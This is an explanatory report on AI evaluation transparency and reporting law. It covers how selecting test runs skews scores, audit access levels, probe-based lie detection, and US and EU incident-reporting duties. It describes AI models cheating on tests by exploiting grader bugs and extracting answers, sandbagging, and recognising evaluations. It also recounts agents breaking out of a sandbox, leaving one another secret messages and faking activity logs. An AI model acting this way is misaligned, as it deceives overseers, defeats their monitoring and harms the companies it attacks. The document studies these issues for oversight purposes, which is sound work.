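Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any task of a certain kind, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its developer has a 20-task test and requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 35% or more. The testers run the whole test five times.

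The standard deviation of one run's score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. On average, the lowest of five such runs is about 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate and the highest is the same distance above it, so the developer should expect a lowest score near 27% and a highest near 53%. The model would need no extra safeguards if the developer published the lowest score but would be well over the limit if it published the highest, even though both are real test results.

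A single run comes out below 35% about a quarter of the time, so with five runs the developer would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one result that low.

If a published score is 25%, or 5 tasks out of 20, a reader who knows the number of tasks can calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. But that calculation assumes that nobody chose the run for its result. If the developer picked it from five runs, a reviewer would need the other four results, or at least a reliable statement of how many runs there were, to correct for the selection.

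With the results of all five runs, the reviewer can average 100 attempts instead of 20. There is still about a 13% chance that the average falls below 35% and the extra safeguards don't apply. A larger test would reduce that risk. The example also exaggerates the problem in one respect, because real tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always solved the same eight tasks and always failed the other twelve, every run would score exactly 40%, and choosing among the runs would make no difference.

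Testers sometimes have good reasons to throw out a run, such as a crashed machine or a faulty task, but the rule they use can still determine the result. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

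METR (2026) reported in June that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its usual harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate solutions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

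METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. At 270 hours, it would complete, half the time, a task that takes a person nearly seven working weeks.

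### Transcripts and the model's reasoning

METR could offer three figures instead of one because it could identify the attempts in which Sol had cheated. In a table of results, an answer obtained by cheating looks the same as an honest one. Failures are ambiguous too, because the model may have refused the task, run out of time, lost its connection to a tool or simply not known what to do. Transcripts let a reviewer check whether successes and failures mean what the score implies. They also let other people challenge the testers' judgement. METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and a reviewer would need those texts to examine that effect.

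The written reasoning matters most when a model can tell that it is in a test. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and found that the model often reasoned about the evaluation environment. That doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But a model that recognises a test could behave better than it would elsewhere, or it could sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a task where doing well might lead its developer to restrict it. Either would make the result look reassuring. Better elicitation does not fully solve this, because the result no longer depends only on the testers' effort.

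According to the Future of Life Institute, Google reports that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro included an automatic check for sandbagging in every risk area. Staff also read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Their findings are useful, but an outsider who has only the summary must trust both the automatic check and the staff's reading of the transcripts.

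A model's reasoning is also evidence only if training has not taught the model to disguise it. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against the reasoning. Anthropic disclosed a bug that led to such training for Opus 4.7, and the Index gives its extent as 7.8%. A reviewer who reads transcripts therefore also needs to know something about the training.

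METR finds it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI caught and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle whether it has, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

Handing over transcripts carries a risk, because a detailed log of a biology test might contain information that the developer is trying to keep from attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers could redact hazardous details that the results do not depend on.

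### Running the test again

A reviewer who can rerun a test can check whether the score is reproducible and whether it holds under different conditions. Rerunning the test requires the tasks, the harness, the grading method and the same version of the model. Transcripts show what happened in the developer's runs, but not what would have happened with better tools or a different prompt.

Outside reviewers cannot reproduce some of the most striking results. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal software, its own evaluation methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public service does not offer. The analysis adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it compared.

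Money is an obstacle too. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses, and the twelve scores cost nearly $360,000. Short access can be just as limiting. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, with one week of access in April 2026. SecureBio reported the dates and that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, so readers know what it tested, but they could not have repeated the test on the same versions.

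### What system cards disclose

Reed and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. Reed and both colleagues had helped write the checklist, so they were applying their own standard, but they asked the companies for objections before finalising their judgements.

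Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but each company met far fewer on any single test. Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria and Anthropic never more than 11 of 23, while OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Only Google DeepMind gave a confidence interval for the virology test, but unlike the other two it left out the human scores. None of the three published an example question or full details of elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

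The study covers three reports from one season and one area of risk, and its authors thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's coding covers newer models and more areas of risk, although it records mainly whether a company mentions something, not how fully. It found these disclosures about elicitation:

| Company and model | More attempts or thinking time | Tools | Version with fewer refusals |
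|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes, in the report on an earlier model | None listed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4, Z.ai GLM 5, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

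Companies may have done work they did not describe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the same version of the model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini afterwards but described the changes. Z.ai published GLM 5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of models' ability to find vulnerabilities in real software, but as a benchmark result, not as part of a risk assessment.

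The best and worst cards therefore differ widely on tasks, attempts and elicitation, but there is little to compare on discarded runs and transcripts. The STREAM checklist covers the number of runs but not the runs a developer left out, and none of the Index's six risk assessment indicators addresses discarded runs or transcripts. A newer reporting template, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), does include whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication. A developer that picked the lowest of five runs could still score well on STREAM by describing that run carefully, unless it also had to state honestly how many runs there were.

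Some of the companies with the thinnest documentation release their models' weights publicly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of open-weight model cards often warn that the model may produce harmful content without naming a test, a failure or the conditions under which safety gets worse. A reviewer can run new tests on these models without permission, and can train them further to remove their refusals. For a closed model with a detailed card, the reviewer knows more about the developer's tests but needs the developer's cooperation to repeat them.

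## How much access, data and computing power a reviewer needs

A reviewer who needs the developer's help to repeat a test can ask for closer access to the model, more queries, or more computing power. Developers are reluctant to give closer access because it could expose trade secrets. The reviewer could do without it if extra queries or computing power were an adequate substitute.

### Degrees of model access

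Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four degrees of model access, with names taken mostly from software testing:

| Degree | What the reviewer can do | What this allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Running test questions, writing attacks by hand |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
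| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights | Studying the model's internal workings, fine-tuning it |
| White-box | Use the whole model, including its weights | The same work, on the reviewer's own copy |

A model's weights are its parameters, and its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token.

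Seeing a model's word probabilities as well as its text can save a reviewer many queries. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous answer. A reviewer who asks ten times and sees only the replies has about an 82% chance of missing it, while one who sees the probabilities may notice it on the first attempt. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns of a risk to the developer, since evaluators could use the probabilities to work out a model's size and other details of its design.

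Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Reviewers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. They can't test a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter blocked its answer. A developer that knows the test questions could also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

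Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum. They also see advantages in it, because queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and show how the system actually behaves. They leave open when a reviewer needs more. Calling black-box access a minimum is compatible with the view that it is not enough. But listing the techniques that deeper access makes possible does not show how much better the results will be.

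A 2025 experiment gives Casper and colleagues some support. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute the difference to access, since the successful teams had the weights and training data while the other team could only send queries. However, the experiment involved only one model and one unsuccessful team, and it doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each contributed.

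Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a second game from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging. In their own experiment, however, the most effective tool did not use the model's internals. They gave language models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated 56 such models with different tools and made up to ten guesses about each. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue a wide range of raw texts outside the chat format, raised this to 58%. One of the tools that read or altered the model's internals lowered it to 22.3%.

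This is evidence that seeing inside a model does not automatically help. It is weaker evidence against giving reviewers access, because the agent often failed to use its tools' output and did not have the training data, which may have been what mattered in the 2025 game. The best black-box tools also need more than a public chat window, so a reviewer would still have to ask for access to use them. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

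### Measuring what each resource adds

Goyal and colleagues compare access, data and computing power by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do a reviewer's job, such as telling lies from honest replies. They vary how much of the reviewed model the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how many parameters it has, and measure how well it does with each combination.

Lines joining the combinations that give equally good results are like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from "many queries, little access" to "few queries, much access", the reviewer can trade one for the other. Where a line runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the audit. The method needs a controlled setting in which the researchers have every level of access and already know the right answers. Its results are a lower bound on how well an audit can do, since a cleverer probe might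 do better with the same resources.

For two of their three tasks, Goyal and colleagues evaluate the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A probe with a high score can still raise many false alarms. One that scores about 0.97 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, it would flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies out of 10,000, so only one in 12 flagged replies would be a lie.

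### Unfair decisions and falsified answers

In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive decision, such as approving a loan. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with only five inputs, on artificial data and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap of 0.10 is a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups, so the improvements from more queries and a larger probe are substantial.

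To measure the difference in a model's approval rates between two groups of applicants, a reviewer needs only the model's outputs, but needs many of them. If the model approves half the applicants in each group and the reviewer checks 50 from each, simple counting estimates the gap with a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error is one point. Access to the model's activations would add little, because the question is about the decisions themselves.

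The second task was to catch a developer that falsifies its answers. When the reviewer asks about one input, the developer returns the model's response to another input that received the opposite decision. A company might do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 more small classifiers, and each query gave the probe one honest and one falsified response to learn from.

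A probe given only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Either decision is plausible on its own, so the probe would have had to learn the whole model to spot the switch. Averaged over all query budgets and probe sizes, adding the model's raw score behind each decision raised the probe's score by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which input the model received. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

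Detection depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the developer substituted the most similar input that reversed the decision. Such inputs tend to lie near the model's dividing line between yes and no, where its raw scores are close to zero, so a probe could detect the switch almost perfectly from those scores. Goyal and colleagues then had the developer pick substitutes that the model decided with similar confidence, which made the switch much harder to detect.

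In both versions the developer hands over real activations, but for the wrong input. A developer that also forged the activations would be harder to catch. A reviewer who can run the model directly can simply enter the query and see the output, so the experiment is most relevant when the developer runs the tests and passes on the results.

### Lies told by language models

The third task used four language models with publicly available weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The lies came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of labelled replies. For the main test, users asked the models whether simple statements were true, and a hidden instruction told the models either to be truthful or to deceive. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got the statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

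The table gives average scores for the largest probe, which has 30,000 parameters. The internal layer is the one nearest the output among those the researchers used.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one internal layer | 3,000 transcripts, with one internal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
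| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, a reviewer with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 for a reviewer with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. The 0.90 score relied on word probabilities, which are already a form of grey-box access. A reviewer with only the text scored 0.86. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although Mistral gained more from them than the other models. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

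More varied data might have narrowed the gap. The collection contains only 482 different statements, so by 3,000 transcripts, most of the added data was new replies about statements already in the probe's training data. A real reviewer would also struggle to get even 100 transcripts like these, because someone has to establish what the model "believes" before a reply can be reliably labeled a lie.

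The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the data and every layer, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar kinds included falsely denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question after a user announces a harmful purpose, deliberately picking the wrong option, and the model misdescribing its own character.

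More training data or access to the model sometimes lowered the probes' scores. With every layer available, the average score on unfamiliar lies was about 0.70 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.67 after training on 3,000. When Llama deliberately picked wrong options, the probe scored 0.57 with text and word probabilities but 0.49 with every layer, which is no better than guessing. The probes did better elsewhere, reaching 0.87 on Qwen's false denials of knowledge.

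Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned partly to recognise traces of the hidden instruction to lie. If so, the high scores in the table overstate how well internal access would reveal lies that a model was not instructed to tell. A reviewer checking a new frontier model for deception would be looking for unfamiliar lies, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure, though it varies a good deal between models and lies.

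### Computing power to run the model

In these experiments, "compute" means the size of the probe, and the largest probe had 200,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model. Larger probes were rarely better at detecting lies or falsified answers, but this is little evidence about tests of dangerous capabilities, where the compute that matters most is used to run the model for a long time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt at a task, often far more than published tests allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the typical limit was 64,000 tokens and theirs was 5 million. They also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in some conditions told them whether each answer was right.

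Scores on several tests, including hacking, kept rising well past the usual token limits. Newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens, so a small fixed budget may understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. Scores on some tests rose much less, possibly because the model had reached its limit or because the set-up restricted it.

A large token budget can reveal abilities that a reviewer with only black-box access would otherwise miss, and the developer does not have to show anyone its weights. It is easier to grant than internal access, but it still carries a risk because an outsider can use a large volume of outputs to distil a rival model.

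### Trading queries for access

Goyal and colleagues suggest that if a developer cannot provide internal access, the developer and reviewer could consider whether more data or computing power would do instead. This seems to work well for the reviewer when testing for a fairness gap. But no number of yes-or-no decisions is enough to detect falsified answers, so the reviewer needs internal access or control over the queries for that test.

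Lie detection falls between these cases. On Mistral, using 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.883, compared with 0.849 for 100 transcripts with an internal layer. The two approaches scored nearly the same on Gemma, but on Qwen the larger set of transcripts did much worse, scoring 0.884 against 0.983. Without word probabilities, the larger set did worse on all four models, though only slightly on Gemma. Extra transcripts therefore made up for the missing internal layer only when word probabilities were also available.

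Queries are also a poor substitute when the behaviour is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a mathematical preprint, considers a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs and otherwise looks exactly like a safe one. If a share ε of randomly drawn test inputs triggers the behaviour, and the reviewer accepts a chance η of missing it, the number of queries needed is

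N ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that one input in 10,000 triggers, a reviewer needs about 30,000 queries. If only one input in a million triggers it, the reviewer needs about 3 million. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, because ordinary answers give no information about which inputs trigger the behaviour. If the trigger works like a cryptographic password, no feasible number of queries will find it.

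Real models may hide their behaviour less well. The AuditBench models trained to hide their flattery still flattered people in ordinary conversation, and the agent reliably noticed. Access to a model's internals is also not enough on its own. Srivastava's white-box reviewer needs a probe that can recognise the trigger. It may also use samples from the model's real use, which the black-box reviewer does not have, so some of the white-box reviewer's advantage may come from better data.

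The hardest part of the bargain is deciding how many queries should replace a given amount of access. The rate differed widely among four open models on a single task, and a reviewer can't calculate it for a closed model without the access that the developer wants to withhold. The developer could measure the rate itself, but the reviewer would then have to trust its figures. In the meantime, a reviewer could ask for access to part of the model's internals. Access to a single layer near the output gave most of the benefit in detecting familiar lies, and a developer that refuses to open the whole model might still agree to share one layer.

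## Duties to report that apply without a request

Regulators often know too little to ask a developer for information, so legislators have written standing duties to report. A standing duty requires a developer to publish or send certain information, without being asked, when a certain event happens or a certain date arrives, whereas a duty to answer lets the developer wait until an authority asks.

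An official can't ask about a training run or an accident she has never heard of, so a standing duty to report may be the only way she finds out. The drawback is that legislators have to describe the reportable events in advance, and the developer usually decides whether a particular event fits the description. The triggers in current laws are the start of a large training run, the release of a model, an accident, and a scheduled reporting date.

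### The European Union

EU law sets the earliest reporting deadline, because developers may have to notify the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP before training starts. The notice discloses the model's existence but little about its risks.

The technical documentation that the AI Act requires for a model above the threshold covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method and data, the compute used, the evaluation results and any adversarial testing. The provider must write this documentation and keep it up to date, but only has to give it to the AI Office on request. Because the provider must keep these records, it can't answer a request by saying that the results were never written down.

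Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office a Model Report, without being asked, by the time they place a model with systemic risk on the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 business days. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and describes the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

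The Code also calls for at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from showing only its best runs, but five samples can miss occasional problems. If a model oversteps its permissions in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five random transcripts will show no violation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, though it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

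The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, and the company can remove commercially sensitive material from it.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Code requires the first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A provider that fails to meet any of these duties risks a fine.

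### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

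The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles the risks of internal use. The company must comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Each developer therefore writes the standard the state will hold it to, which gives it a reason to make that standard loose.

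A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was an early test of this arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group compared the company's framework with its safety report on the model and claimed that OpenAI had broken the law. According to the safety report, extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. Based on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy. The watchdog could make its complaint only because both documents were public, but outsiders could not settle the dispute from them because the evidence about autonomy was inside the company.

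Developers must also publish a report, which can be a system card, when they release a model, and send the state a summary of internal-use risk every three months. A developer that redacts a published document must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. These rules do not cover the summaries, which the developer writes itself, so it can leave information out without indicating the omission.

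Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

Noticing that a report is missing may be harder than punishing the company for it. The Act relies partly on insiders, protecting employees who assess safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation and requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission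 Local.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, whereas the final Act covers the same models as California's law.

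New York's reporting system differs from California's mainly in who runs it. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the department can accept federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative to the state's. The office can also write its own rules, so New York may be able to clarify what developers have to report without new legislation.

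Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Accounts of the agreement in December 2025 had put it at $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to the same class of large developers. They must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of risks from internal use of their models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

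Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins describes as a compliance audit. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, and might not test the model. Still, this is the only one of the three state laws that requires an outsider to check the developer's own account.

The audits very probably begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date for the framework and the audits, and 1 January 2027 for the Act's disclosure and whistleblower provisions. The Illinois Senate Republicans also give 2028 for the audits. Hoodline (2026), describing the bill before it became law, gives 1 January 2027 for the audits.

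Hoodline adds that companies will have to send copies of the audit reports to the state, publish redacted versions, and keep the full reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. This retention rule is more useful than California's. If a company releases a model in 2028 and withdraws it in 2034, Illinois would require it to keep the audit report until 2039. California would let it discard the unredacted release documents in 2033, while the model was still in use.

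| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
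| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models in all three states. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours will normally meet every state deadline except those for imminent danger.

### The federal bill

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework.

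A section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes. The maximum for one day would be ten times California's maximum for an entire violation. In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. The word "new" suggests that existing state laws might survive, but states could have trouble strengthening them.

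In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed H.R. 9925 as pending in committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. In December, the podcast host Wiblin wrote in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that people in Washington thought Congress had almost no chance of overriding state AI laws before the session ended. His account is second-hand, but it fits the bill's lack of visible progress.

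### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

In the attack, AI agents broke out of a developer's network and into another company's servers. OpenAI did not have to report it, although California's law on frontier AI had been in force for six months. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which they summarise as covering death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

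The attack clearly falls outside most of the definition's four parts. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model each count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A swarm of agents can therefore escape and break into a company without meeting the loss-of-control part, if nobody gets hurt. Harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act defines that risk as involving more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

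It is less obvious whether the remaining part, which concerns deception, applies. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the Act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and was not designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI.

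According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. Whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and caused limited damage. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents evading their developer's monitoring while attacking another company is exactly the sort of warning the clause was for. The attack was arguably reportable, though most accounts treat the question as settled.

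The state took the narrower view. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings later that month, so officials may not have known about the faked logs when he spoke. The office later told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

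A report might not have revealed much anyway. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The report would have been exempt from public-records requests. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. Unless another law prevented it, a company could meet its reporting duty with a single paragraph and then delete the transcripts.

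State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Under that bill, a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested would have counted as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill fits this case much better because it did not require anyone to have been hurt. But it too depended on a judgement about increased risk, and OpenAI would have made that judgement first.

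The gap affects more than one company. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these triggered the Act. According to KQED, nobody in government can say how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. New York's law will not close the gap because it uses the same definition, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

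OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in July, because the deadline applies only once an incident meets the law's definition. A duty to report any unauthorised access to outside systems by a developer's models, whatever the damage, would have covered the attack and left much less to interpretation.

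### Models used only inside the company

The attack has strengthened the case for reporting on internal models because one of the models involved had not been released. Duties that begin at release don't cover the period before it, when a company's staff and agents are already using its most capable model. People outside the company cannot protect themselves from a model they don't know exists. The risk may also be greater before release than after, because safeguards may be off. For its hacking test, OpenAI deliberately disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

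Developers have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents involving them, as *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, points out. IAPS wants secure channels for companies and the government to share such information. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena also argue that the attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

EU law is weaker on models used only inside a company than on released models. A recital to the AI Act says a provider's obligations should not apply to its own model if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that trained a very large model only to help its own researchers might therefore argue that it had no duty to report to the Commission. That argument would weaken once the model helped build a product for sale,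 and the company would probably plan to sell something eventually.

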